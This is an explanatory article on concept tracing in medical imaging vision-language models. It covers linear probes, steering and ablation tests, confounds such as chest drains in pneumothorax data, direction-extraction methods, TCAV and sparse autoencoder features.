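# Concept tracing in medical imaging models: testing whether a decodable finding is used in the answer

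## What it means for a model to carry a finding and to use it

Concept tracing is a set of tests for medical imaging models that give written answers to written questions about an image. The tests concern clinical findings, which are observations that are present or absent in the image, such as a fracture or a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Researchers can often predict a finding from the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. The answer may not depend on those numbers, so the tests check whether it does.

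Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, describe a case where models carry a finding but don't use it in their answers. They asked several open models whether a chest X-ray showed a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall. The films came from SIIM-ACR, a public dataset, and radiologists had outlined a pneumothorax on 432 of them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical adaptation of it, both answered "no" on all 432, including the 144 with the largest pneumothoraces. Kale and Bajwa then trained a simple classifier on the internal state from which each model produces the first word of its answer. Given one film with a pneumothorax and one without, the classifier gave the higher score to the film with the pneumothorax about 72% of the time for Qwen and 75% for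 HuatuoGPT, where guessing would give 50%. So the models answer "no" on many films that the classifier labels positive.

### From the image to the answer

A model of this kind has three main parts. The vision encoder divides the X-ray into small patches and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each. The connector turns those vectors into inputs for a language model, called the decoder. The decoder receives these inputs together with the question, which software has already split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and writes the answer one token at a time.

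The decoder contains a stack of transformer layers. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. An activation is the vector that a network computes at one layer and one token position for a given input. In a model with seven or eight billion parameters, an activation contains a few thousand numbers.

After the last layer, the decoder converts the activation at the final position of the prompt into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these logits into probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, only the "yes" and "no" logits matter much. Softmax divides both by the same total, so the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit equals log P(yes) − log P(no). Kale and Bajwa measured this margin on ChestX-ray14, a larger dataset whose labels come from written reports. On films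 with a pneumothorax, the margin averaged −3.91 for Qwen, −1.10 for HuatuoGPT, and +1.41 for Lingshu-7B, another medical adaptation of the same Qwen model. Lingshu found 67% of the cases.

The classifier in the opening case is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in an activation *h* by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant to give *w·h + c*. Researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *c* to labelled examples and leave the network frozen. A direction is a unit-length vector *d* in the same space, meant to stand for a finding, and the product *d·h* measures how far an activation lies along it. Scaling a probe's weights to unit length gives one candidate for *d*.

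### Decodable and used

A finding is decodable when a probe can predict it from activations on cases outside the probe's training data. Whatever the activations contain about a pneumothorax was already in the pixels. Alain and Bengio (2016) point out in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that later layers add no new information about the image and only put existing information into a more convenient form. A high probe score therefore means that the finding is in a form that a linear classifier can detect, which can be true even if the network has learned nothing. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random, untrained weights cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%.

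A model uses a finding when changing the finding's internal representation changes the model's answer in the expected way. This definition covers two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is sufficiency, which means that changing the representation can change the answer. To test it, a researcher might add the pneumothorax direction to the activations of a normal film and check whether the model answers "yes". The second is necessity, which means that the answer ordinarily depends on the representation. To test this, the researcher would start from a film on which the model correctly reports a pneumothorax, remove the representation, and check whether the "yes" disappears.

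Either claim can hold without the other. If a decoder holds two copies of a finding, removing one may leave the answer unchanged even though adding to either would change it. A strong push along a direction may also change the answer through a pathway that no real image activates. Some correct answers don't depend on the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) gave a medical model only the text of the questions, and it still scored 91.8% on the part of their test where every finding was present.

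### A two-number example

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (*a*, *b*). Both are +1 when the finding is present and −1 when it is absent. The model computes the score 2*a* and answers "yes" if the score is positive.

A probe on *b* alone is right every time, so the finding is perfectly decodable from *b*. But *b* plays no part in the answer. For a film without the finding, (−1, −1), changing *b* to +1, or even to 100, leaves the score at −2. A probe on *a* would be exactly as accurate as the probe on *b*, so an investigator could not tell from probe accuracy which of the two numbers affects the answer.

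A common way to extract a direction is to subtract the mean activation of the negative cases from the mean of the positive ones. The means here are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the difference is (2, 2), and scaling it to unit length gives *d* = (1, 1)/√2. Steering adds a multiple of such a direction, α*d*, to the activations while the network runs. This raises *a* by α/√2 and the score by √2α. With α = 2√2, the activation of the negative film moves from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), the score rises from −2 to +2, and the answer changes from "no" to "yes". The steering test has succeeded by the usual standard, even though the *b* part of the direction contributed nothing to the change in the score.

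Removal has the same weakness. Subtracting the component of (1, 1) along *d* leaves (0, 0), so the score drops from 2 to 0 and the model no longer answers "yes". Only an intervention on *b* alone would expose the mistake, because setting *b* to zero leaves (1, 0) and the score stays at 2.

Steering along a direction that mixes two components, *a* and *b*, can move the activation from a typical negative state to a typical positive one that the network does produce, and the answer changes with it. The direction works as intended as long as *a* and *b* always move together, but problems arise when they stand for different things. Suppose *a* is a chest drain, the tube that clinicians insert to let the trapped air out, and *b* is the pneumothorax. If most of the positive films in a dataset also show a drain, steering along the mixed direction will change the answer about pneumothorax even in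 a model that responds only to the drain.

Kale and Bajwa encountered this confound. Many of the pneumothorax films in ChestX-ray14 were taken after treatment and show a drain. When they kept only the positives without a visible drain, the probe's score (the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.545 to 0.421 for Qwen and from 0.613 to 0.411 for HuatuoGPT. These numbers are uncertain because only 92 films qualified, and a model rather than a radiologist had judged whether a drain was there. Kale and Bajwa regard the radiologist-outlined films as the decisive test, and the probe did better on those. But an outline confirms only that a pneumothorax is present, not that the film is free of a drain, so the better score reduces the concern without removing it.

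With a small change, the same arithmetic reproduces a model that always answers "no". Let the score be 2*a* − 5, which is −3 when the finding is present and −7 when it is absent. The written answer is "no" in both cases, although the score still depends on *a* and ranks the films perfectly. Qwen shows a much weaker version of this pattern. It answered "no" for all 864 ChestX-ray14 films (432 with a pneumothorax, 432 without), but ranking them by the yes-no margin gives 0.586, a little above chance. A claim that a model uses a finding therefore has to specify both the intervention and the outcome, because an intervention can change a logit without changing the answer. Kale and Bajwa describe the finding as "suppressed at the output", but they changed nothing inside the models, and they acknowledge among their limitations that the probe demonstrates decodability and not use.

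Steering and replacement can also create an effect, rather than misattribute an existing one. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov and colleagues (2023) constructed a network with three hidden numbers. The first varies with the input but has no influence on the output. The second could influence the output but stays the same for every input. Normally, only the third determines how the output changes with the input. They copied activations from one input to another, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves the third number untouched. The output changed exactly as if they had copied the third number, because variation in the first number had pushed the second away from its constant value and activated a normally inactive path. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) concludes that the network itself does not produce such an effect. In the terms used above, this is sufficiency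 without necessity.

### Mismatches in trained networks

Toy examples prove only that decodability and use can occur separately. Evidence on whether they do so in practice comes largely from outside medicine. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes in synthetic images. They then used a technique called activation patching, in which they copied the activation at an object's position in one image over the corresponding activation in another image with a different count, and recorded the predicted number.

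In the middle layers, patching in an object's activation from another image could change the predicted count to that image's count, although probes recovered the count from those activations only poorly. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the object positions with over 90% accuracy, but patching those positions had no effect. Huang and Chang suggest that the network has already gathered the count at a separate summary position, but they call this explanation preliminary. The task is artificial and they patched only 20 pairs of images, but one network is enough to show that both mismatches between decoding and use occur.

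Qwen3-VL-8B, a larger, general-purpose vision-language model, gives a more extreme example. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares directions in this model by how well they distinguish two kinds of reasoning task. The direction with the strongest effect under intervention had an accuracy of only 0.540, compared with an average of 0.825 for random directions, so choosing a direction by its probe score would have missed it.

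*MedProb* (2026) includes a similar but milder case from medical question answering, in which the model correctly answered whether an image shows lung tissue but the probe got it wrong. This is only one example, and a probe may fail just because the information is not encoded linearly at the layer tested. A low probe score therefore does not prove that a model answers without using the finding.

### From probes to concept tracing

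Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes as a way to test whether a given part of a model contains any information about some factor. They worked with image classifiers and fitted a separate probe at each layer. They compared the probes to thermometers, since both can take readings at many points without altering what they measure. They made no claim about whether the model uses the information a probe finds.

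Later work often drew stronger conclusions from probes than that. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of their use on language models, traces the problem to how probes are trained. Researchers first train the original model on its own task, then separately train the probe on the model's stored activations and a different task. Because the probe's training does not involve the model's predictions, the probe can reveal a correlation between activations and a property but cannot show that the property is involved in the model's output. Belinkov cites an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property. To test whether a model uses a property, Belinkov recommends intervening on the representations.

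Harrison.ai, a radiology software company, gave the name "concept tracing" to a procedure that combines probing with intervention. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) extract a direction for each finding and list four lines of evidence: whether the direction separates positive from negative cases, where in the network it is strongest, how it relates to the directions for other findings, and what happens when they steer the model along it. They take activations from the decoder's residual stream at the last token of the prompt and from the output of the connector, which they call the "bridger", before the question has had any influence. Only steering changes anything inside the model, so only steering provides evidence about use, and it most directly tests sufficiency. To test necessity, researchers must also remove the finding's representation from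 positive cases or alter the image itself.

Harrison.Rad 1.5, the model Mall and colleagues traced, drafts radiology reports and answers questions about images. It accepts text and images in any order and covers two-dimensional X-rays of the chest, limbs and joints, abdomen, spine and pelvis, as well as mammograms. Its developers trained it on roughly 6.5 million studies, from which they derived about 18 million conversations. No regulator has cleared it for clinical use. Mall and colleagues describe their explainability methods as "exploratory" and as early steps, not as a validated capability. They deliberately omit the model's internal architecture, so an outside group could not repeat the tests from the report alone. They applied concept tracing to 41 findings. The directions separated held-out cases well on average, and steering produced the full expected pattern for 19 findings.

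### Monitoring and intervention

Mall and colleagues argue that the distinction matters clinically because only a finding that the model uses gives a reliable way to monitor the model or intervene on it. This is hard to dispute for intervention, since an engineer who wants to stop a model from missing pneumothoraces gains nothing by adjusting *b*.

The claim seems too strong for monitoring, because whether it holds depends on what someone wants to monitor. A hospital could run a pneumothorax probe beside the model and flag each film on which the two disagree. This requires only that the finding be decodable, and it would be most useful where the model fails to use what its activations contain. With the probe scores that Kale and Bajwa report for Qwen and HuatuoGPT, it would also raise many false alarms. But decodability is not enough for someone who wants to know why the model answered as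 it did. An accurate pneumothorax probe does not show whether a "yes" depends on the chest drain.

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied a language model that answered medical questions from text alone. Liu could decode a recurring pattern of failure from the model's activations, but 29 versions of steering did not reliably improve its answers. A probe on the same activations still helped to identify answers that were likely to be wrong, so that the system could withhold them. On new questions, the probe ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 61% of the time, which is modest but better than the five other measures of uncertainty that Liu tried.

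## Choosing the images and extracting a direction

Concept tracing starts with two sets of images, one with the finding and one without. The investigator runs both sets through the model, records the activations and computes a direction from the difference. Any average difference between the two sets of images can enter that direction, so the choice of images largely determines what the direction represents.

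### A confounded label

The best-known example is again the chest drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a convolutional network that other researchers had trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain, then checked every pneumothorax in the test set and found drains in 80% of them. The network's AUC (the chance that a random positive film scores above a random negative one) was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. It therefore did worse on untreated patients, who are in the most danger. The paper uses "hidden stratification" to mean the general problem of one label covering subgroups on which a model performs very differently.

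Those figures are from 2019 and describe one older network, but others have since found the same pattern. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) reports results for a similar network trained on CheXpert, a dataset from Stanford. Its AUC was 0.85 on films with drains and 0.77 on films without. On films from ChestX-ray14, the same network scored 0.81 with drains and 0.66 without.

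Newer image encoders haven't removed the problem. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained small classifiers on the frozen outputs of two medical encoders, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight. In their training data, a drain appeared in 75% of the films with a pneumothorax and 25% of the films without a pneumothorax. When the test films followed this pattern, the classifiers scored 0.88 to 0.90. When the test films reversed it, so that the pneumothoraces had no drain and the other films did, the scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.64. A DenseNet, a convolutional network trained end to end, scored only 0.23 on the reversed films, which means it usually ranked a film with a drain and no pneumothorax above one with a pneumothorax and no drain. Each score comes from about 50 test films, so the exact values are uncertain, but the drops are far too large to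 be noise.

Kina and Petersen then adjusted the scores separately for films with and without a drain. This raised the DenseNet's score on the reversed films from 0.23 to 0.73, so its activations contained information about the pneumothorax itself, but the final classifier had mixed it with information about the drain.

A direction can mix them in the same way. Suppose that a pneumothorax adds a vector *f* to the activation and a drain adds a vector *g*. If a share *p* of the positive films and a share *q* of the negative films show a drain, then subtracting the mean activation of the negatives from that of the positives gives

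*f* + (*p* − *q*)*g*.

With the 75% and 25% from Kina and Petersen's training data, the result is *f* + 0.5*g*. A drain is dense and sharply outlined, while a pneumothorax may appear only as a faint line near the edge of the lung, so the drain component, 0.5*g*, could easily be longer than the pneumothorax component, *f*.

This contamination comes from the images, not from how the model uses them. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that outlines the lungs and then classifies the most suspicious patches. The paper reports comparable performance with and without drains. Even in a system like that, badly chosen films would produce a direction containing *g* if the activations registered the drain at all.

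The drain term cancels when *p* equals *q*, so an investigator can either exclude every film with a drain or include drains equally often in both sets. Removing drains from the positives alone is a mistake, because *p* becomes zero while *q* may not, and the direction is then *f* − *qg*. Exclusion is simpler, but it left Kale and Bajwa with few pneumothorax films.

Either remedy requires knowing which films show a drain, and neither ChestX-ray14 nor CheXpert originally came with drain labels. For CheXpert, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues had two data science students label films until they had found 300 pneumothoraces with a drain. For ChestX-ray14, *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a detector trained on NEATX, a set of drain annotations covering part of the dataset. The detector found every drain in a held-out test and was 97.1% accurate, although its labels for other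 films may still contain some errors. Kina and Petersen used a weaker detector, with an AUC of 0.84 on 60 images, so they kept only the films with its most confident predictions.

### Labels, matching and splitting

The labels for the finding need the same scrutiny. In most large chest X-ray datasets, software assigns them by scanning written reports for mentions of each finding. In *German CheXpert Chest X-ray Radiology Report Labeler* (2023), a pneumothorax classifier trained on manual labels from several readers reached an AUC of 0.934, while one trained on labels that software had extracted from reports reached 0.858. The software had a sensitivity of 0.997 and a specificity of 0.991 for pneumothorax, so its errors in reading the reports are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

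Random omissions do little harm to a difference of means. If some positives end up among the negatives by chance, the two means move closer together, but the direction from one to the other stays the same. Omissions do more harm when reports leave out some kinds of case more often than others. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied MURA, a dataset of bone and joint X-rays with a single label for "abnormal". The label was present on 92% of the films with a fracture but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease. A direction for "abnormal" computed from these labels would lean towards fractures, because many of the degenerative joints would be in the negative set. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave out findings that seem unimportant in a given case.

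The hospital a film comes from can affect a network's activations as much as the finding does. When Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues plotted their network's activations, many films with and without a pneumothorax from one dataset lay closer to each other than to films with the same label from the other dataset. If an investigator took positives mainly from one hospital and negatives mainly from another, the resulting direction would separate them very well but might reflect the hospital more than the finding. Scanners and X-ray views can have the same effect. Staff usually take anterior-posterior films of patients who are too ill to stand, so a set of severe cases will contain more of these films. *Explaining medical AI performance disparities across sites with confounder Shapley value analysis* (2021), which compares pneumothorax models across three US hospitals, considers view, age, sex,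 image size and other diseases as possible causes of the differences in performance.

These attributes are often related, so matching on one can remove a difference that seemed to come from another. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that a pneumothorax model performed differently on men and women in CheXpert, but that the difference was no longer significant once chest drains were equally common in both sexes in the test set. Matching on sex alone would not have controlled for drains.

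Investigators also need to use each patient's films either to compute the direction or to test it, not both. ChestX-ray14 contains 112,120 films from 30,805 patients, an average of about 3.6 each. If the same patient appears in both sets, a direction can score well by capturing something particular to that patient's anatomy. *More slices, less truth* observes that magnetic resonance imaging studies with randomly chosen test images usually report over 95% accuracy, while those that split the images by patient report 60% to 90%. Kina and Petersen avoid the problem by using only one film per patient.

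In their tracing of Harrison.Rad 1.5, Mall and colleagues also compute each direction within a single imaging domain, either chest X-rays or X-rays of bones and joints. Otherwise, nearly all the positive films for rib fracture would be chest films, while the negatives might include knees and wrists, and a direction that separated chests from limbs would seem to detect rib fractures very well. This restriction doesn't control for differences within a domain, such as drains, views and hospitals, and they describe no matching on these when explaining how they computed the directions.

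### Where to read the activations

A multimodal model offers several places to record activations, and a direction from one place answers a different question from a direction at another.

The earliest place to extract a direction is the output of the vision encoder. A direction extracted there tests whether the encoder represents the finding linearly, before the question has any influence. But the connector may discard part of this output, so a finding that is decodable in the encoder may never reach the part of the model that writes the answer.

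Reading after the connector avoids that uncertainty. The connector in Harrison.Rad 1.5 produces a set of vectors, or slots, which Mall and colleagues pool into one vector per image before computing a direction. Pooling weakens the signal from small findings. If a fracture affects only one of, say, 64 slots, averaging divides its contribution by 64 but divides independent noise by only 8, the square root of 64. The fracture's signal-to-noise ratio is then one-eighth of what it was in the single slot. A weak result on pooled activations may therefore mean that the finding is confined to a small area, not that the connector has lost it.

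Inside the decoder, the investigator can read the activations at the image token positions. In most decoders each position draws only on itself and earlier ones, so these activations depend on the question only if it comes before the image. They can show where in the picture the model represents a finding, but the decoder may already have copied the information elsewhere. Huang and Chang's counting network, for example, no longer responded to changes at the object positions in its final layers.

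The last prompt token is the closest to the answer, and by that point the model has combined the image with the question. If the wording differs between positive and negative cases, the direction will partly encode the wording. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) holds the entire prompt fixed and changes only the image the question is about.

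Even with a fixed prompt such as "Is there a pneumothorax?", a model that is usually correct will answer "yes" for most positive films and "no" for most negative ones. The direction will then contain the model's preparation for saying "yes" along with whatever represents the pneumothorax, and adding it to the activations could raise the score for "yes" through that preparation alone. One safeguard is to compute the direction with a prompt that has the same answer for both groups. Another is to balance the groups by the model's answer as well as by the finding. In Kale and Bajwa's experiment, Qwen wrote "no" for every film, so its answer happened to be the same for both groups.

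### Difference of means and logistic regression

Mall and colleagues mainly use the difference of means, scaled to unit length. With μ₊ and μ₋ for the mean activations of the positive and negative cases, the direction is

*d* = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖.

They cite Marks and Tegmark, who found that this simple estimate had more causal influence on a model's outputs than more elaborate probes did.

Their alternative is logistic regression with an L2 penalty, a common way to train a linear probe. For each case *i*, let *h*ᵢ be the activation and let *y*ᵢ be +1 if the finding is present and −1 if it is absent. The method chooses the weights *w* and the constant *c* that minimise

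Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−*y*ᵢ(*w·h*ᵢ + *c*))) + λ‖*w*‖².

The first term is small when the probe gives the right answer with confidence. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. Some penalty is necessary because an activation contains thousands of numbers and an investigator may have only a few hundred cases. Many weightings will then separate the training cases perfectly, but most of them will fail on new cases.

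As the penalty λ grows, the logistic regression weights shrink towards zero and the direction of *w* approaches that of the difference of means. A small λ lets the weights use correlations between the numbers in the activation. Two investigators who both report "a logistic regression direction" may therefore have quite different vectors if they chose different penalties.

### Why the best classifier can point the wrong way

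Suppose that an activation consists of two numbers,

*x*₁ = *s* + *n* and *x*₂ = *n*,

where *s* is +1 if the finding is present and −1 if it is absent. The number *n* is noise that has nothing to do with the finding. It might be the exposure of the film, for instance. It follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.

The mean activation is (1, 0) for the positive cases and (−1, 0) for the negative cases. The difference is (2, 0), so the direction is (1, 0), which points along *x*₁ alone. It is a mediocre classifier, with an AUC of about 0.76, because the two groups' scores are centred on 1 and −1 but each group has a standard deviation of 2, so they overlap heavily.

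A classifier with the weights (1, −1) computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *s* and is right every time because *x*₂ measures the noise, which the subtraction removes. On its own, *x*₂ is useless for detecting the finding because it has the same distribution in both groups.

The difference matters when the investigator changes the activation. To turn the activation for a negative film into the one for the same film with the finding present, *s* has to go from −1 to +1 while *n* stays the same. This requires adding (2, 0), a step along the difference of means. A step along the classifier's weights, such as (1, −1), also raises *x*₁ − *x*₂ by 2, but it lowers *n* by 1. The result resembles the activation for a film with the finding and a different exposure. If a later part of the model uses *x*₂ for another purpose, its output will change too, and the investigator may attribute that change to the finding.

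Neuroscientists met this problem earlier when they tried to interpret classifiers trained on brain recordings. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that such classifiers often put weight on locations with no relevant signal, just to cancel correlated noise. Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction in 2014, which *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* gives as

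*a* = Σₓ*w*,

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The vector *w* shows how to read the signal and *a* shows how the signal appears in the data. In the example, *x*₁ has variance 5, *x*₂ has variance 4, and their covariance is 4. Multiplying this matrix by (1, −1) gives (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0), the same direction as the difference of means.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, tested whether the distinction matters in trained image networks. They needed cases where they knew the right direction, so they inserted artificial features into images. They put timestamps on some melanoma pictures and brightened some hand X-rays from a dataset for estimating children's bone age. They also used synthetic pictures of birds. The change in activation between the same image with and without a feature gave them the true direction for that feature. In all 13 convolutional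 layers of the network they examined, and on all three datasets, the difference of means lay closer to the true direction than the weights of a linear classifier did. The classifier was better at separating the images, as the two-number example predicts.

Pahde and colleagues also found that the classifier's direction was sensitive to the scale of the activations. If one number in the activation is a thousand times larger than the others, a small weight on it has the same effect as a large weight on another, so it contributes little to the direction. Rescaling the activations before training improved the classifier's directions but didn't close the gap.

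Mall and colleagues' results favour the difference of means for interventions, but a true direction computed from paired images isolates a feature that changes by itself, whereas real findings occur alongside drains, older age and other diseases. The difference of means includes every attribute that is more common in one set of images, in proportion to the imbalance. Logistic regression can give a drain little weight if the finding is easy to detect without it and enough films show one without the other. When the finding is faint, the drain helps prediction and the classifier will use it, as the classifiers that Kina and Petersen trained did. Careful matching of the two sets is therefore most important for the difference of means.

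### Concept activation vectors

Medical researchers were extracting directions for findings well before multimodal models were common, often with TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV for image classifiers. The user collects images that show a concept, such as stripes, and random images. A linear classifier separates the activations of the two sets, and its weights, scaled to unit length, form the concept activation vector *v*.

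Kim and colleagues then measure how the score for a class, such as "zebra", responds to a very small step along *v*. If *h*(*a*) is the score as a function of the activation *a*, the sensitivity for one image is

*S* = ∇*h*(*a*)·*v*,

where ∇*h* is the gradient, the vector of slopes of the score with respect to each number in the activation. The TCAV score is the fraction of images in the class for which *S* is positive. It counts only the sign, so a concept that barely affects every zebra gets the same score as one that affects every zebra strongly.

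Any two sets of images will yield a vector, even if there is no meaningful difference between them. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random images, typically 500 times, and accept a concept only if the scores consistently differ from 0.5.

They also applied the method to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They compared the model's sensitivity to diagnostic signs with a specialist's knowledge, and report that the method was informative where the two differed. *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2024) describes a later experiment on the same disease, which used 20 different sets of negative images for each sign and tested the scores for statistical significance.

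Repetition detects unstable directions but not ones that are wrong in the same way each time. In the earlier example with *x*₁ and *x*₂, suppose the model's score is −*x*₂, so it ignores the finding. Its gradient is (0, −1), and the classifier's direction is (1, −1)/√2, so the sensitivity is 1/√2 for every image and the TCAV score is 1. New random images would produce the same direction and the same score. With the difference of means, (1, 0), the sensitivity is zero, which is correct. Confounded images cause a similar failure with either direction, because a drain that appears in most of the positive images will still be there however often the investigator replaces the negatives.

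Janizek and colleagues adapted the method to multimodal models. They wanted to test tens of thousands of concepts, too many to label by hand, so they used a separate model that matches images with text to score how well each word describes each image. They fitted a regularised linear regression to predict these scores from the activation at the last prompt token, and measured how a small step along the resulting direction changed the probability of an answer such as "malignant".

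To check the method, they trained a model on synthetic images in which a feature, such as a colour, went with one label, then tested it on images in which the feature went with the opposite label. A method using only correlations between images and answers identified the feature's true effect 18% of the time, while their gradient-based method did so 92% of the time. Their method failed on positional features, such as whether an object was on the left or the right. This is worrying for radiology, where the side of a finding is part of the diagnosis.

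The directions did not always represent the concepts they were named after. A direction gets its name from the labels, and looking at its highest-scoring images is an easy way to check whether the name fits. When the model classified skin lesions, two of the important concepts were "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin). Janizek and colleagues found that the highest-scoring images for these concepts contained blue and purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. They confirmed their suspicion about the ink by adding ink marks to images. On chest X-rays from CheXpert, they relied on the highest-scoring films to conclude that a concept named "wiring" responded to pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads.

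### Sparse autoencoder features

The methods described so far require the investigator to choose a finding in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks activations down into many candidate features without using labels, and the investigator then looks for features that correspond to a finding.

The autoencoder is a small network that takes an activation *x*, computes a much longer vector *z*, and tries to reconstruct *x* from it:

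*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x*) and *x̂* = *W*_d*z*.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *W*ₑ and *W*_d are matrices of learned weights. Training minimises

‖*x̂* − *x*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁,

where the first term measures the error of the reconstruction and the second adds up the numbers in *z*. The second term makes every active feature costly, so the network learns to describe each activation with only a few of them. Each feature has its own column in *W*_d, and that column is a direction in activation space. The reconstruction is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The hope is that a feature that is active only occasionally will correspond to one recognisable thing, whereas a single number in the original activation often responds to several unrelated things.

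*Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) applied this to Mammo-CLIP, an existing image encoder trained on mammograms and their reports. A classifier on top of the encoder predicts whether a mammogram shows a mass or a suspicious calcification, a calcium deposit that can be a sign of cancer. Nakka trained the autoencoder on the encoder's last layer, where each position in the image has an activation of 2,048 numbers, and expanded each activation to 16,384 features. The images came from VinDr-Mammo, a public dataset of about 20,000 mammograms from 5,000 patients.

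Before interpreting any features, Nakka checked how much information the autoencoder lost. Replacing the activations with their reconstructions lowered the AUC for masses from 0.856 to 0.855 in a Mammo-CLIP model fine-tuned for the task, and from 0.786 to 0.763 in the original model. The reconstructions therefore kept most of the information the classifier used.

Nakka first used the labels in the next step, computing each feature's mean strength over all positions in all the images with the finding, and separately in those without it, then ranking the features within each group. Nakka then ran two interventions on the highest-ranked features from both groups combined. The first kept these features and set all others to zero, which tests whether they are sufficient for the prediction. The second set them to zero and kept the rest, which tests whether they are necessary. Keeping as few as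 10 features per group nearly restored the original AUC in several cases, and removing more than 10 caused it to drop sharply.

Some of the features matched the findings. In Nakka's heatmaps for suspicious calcification, 7 of the 10 highest-ranked features were strongly active inside the area that radiologists had marked. But when Nakka compared boxes drawn around the active areas with the radiologists' boxes, no feature had an average precision above 0.32, where 1 would be perfect. For masses, four features scored between 0.29 and 0.32 and three scored zero. One feature responded to the background of the image and stayed active whether or not a calcification was present.

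The ranking is likely to pick such features because it selects those most active in the positive images without comparing their activity in the negative ones. A feature that is always on will therefore rank highly in both groups. Subtracting the two groups' means, as in the simpler method, would have cancelled it out.

This also makes the result of the second intervention hard to interpret. Removing the most active features takes away a large part of the activation, and the classifier might fail after any disturbance of that size. Nakka doesn't report the natural comparison, which is to remove other features of similar strength. The experiment does show that the classifier depends on a small group of features, some of which overlap with the marked lesions, but it doesn't show which of them matter, because Nakka removed them as a group. It also measured the output of a classifier attached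 to an image encoder, so it doesn't test the step where a multimodal model turns an image into a written answer.

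## Checking that the direction separates cases

After computing a direction, an investigator tests how well it separates held-out films, which come from other patients and were not used to compute it. The original films can't provide this test, because some direction would separate them perfectly even if they had been grouped at random.

### Gap, effect size and AUC

In their tracing of Harrison.Rad 1.5, Mall and colleagues use three measures to summarise the held-out films' projections onto the direction, *d·h*.

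The projection gap is the mean projection of the positive films minus the mean projection of the negative ones. It depends on the scale of the activations, so the same gap can be large in one layer and trivial in another. Cohen's *d* removes the scale by dividing the gap by the pooled standard deviation. Since *d* already stands for the direction, let *D* stand for Cohen's measure:

*D* = (*m*₊ − *m*₋) / *s*, with *s*² = [(*n*₊ − 1)*s*₊² + (*n*₋ − 1)*s*₋²] / (*n*₊ + *n*₋ − 2).

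Here *m*, *s* and *n* are the mean projection, the standard deviation and the number of films in each group, and the plus or minus sign marks the positive or negative group. The third measure, ROC-AUC, depends only on the ranking of the films, not on distances.

*D* and the AUC are closely linked. Suppose the projections in both groups follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ. The difference between a random positive and a random negative then has mean *D*σ and standard deviation √2σ, and the probability that it is above zero is

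AUC = Φ(*D*/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. In the earlier example with *x*₁ and *x*₂, the difference of means had a gap of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, so *D* is 1 and the formula gives the AUC of 0.76 stated there.

### The scores for Harrison.Rad 1.5

Mall and colleagues report a mean AUC of 0.873 and a mean *D* of 1.82 for 17 chest findings, and means of 0.895 and 1.91 for 24 findings on bone and joint films. The AUCs range from 0.776 for pleural effusion to 0.999 for scoliosis on chest films and for loose bodies (free fragments of bone or cartilage in a joint).

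Devices and large changes of shape score highest among the chest findings, with 0.995 for overinflated lungs, 0.965 for a breathing tube and 0.956 for a pacemaker. Six findings score below 0.80, including pneumothorax, consolidation and pleural effusion, which are common reasons for taking a chest film. Pleural effusion has a *D* of 1.08, so a cut-off halfway between the two means would correctly classify about 71% of the films with an effusion and about 71% of those without. If one film in ten showed an effusion, only about one in five of the films above the cut-off would have one.

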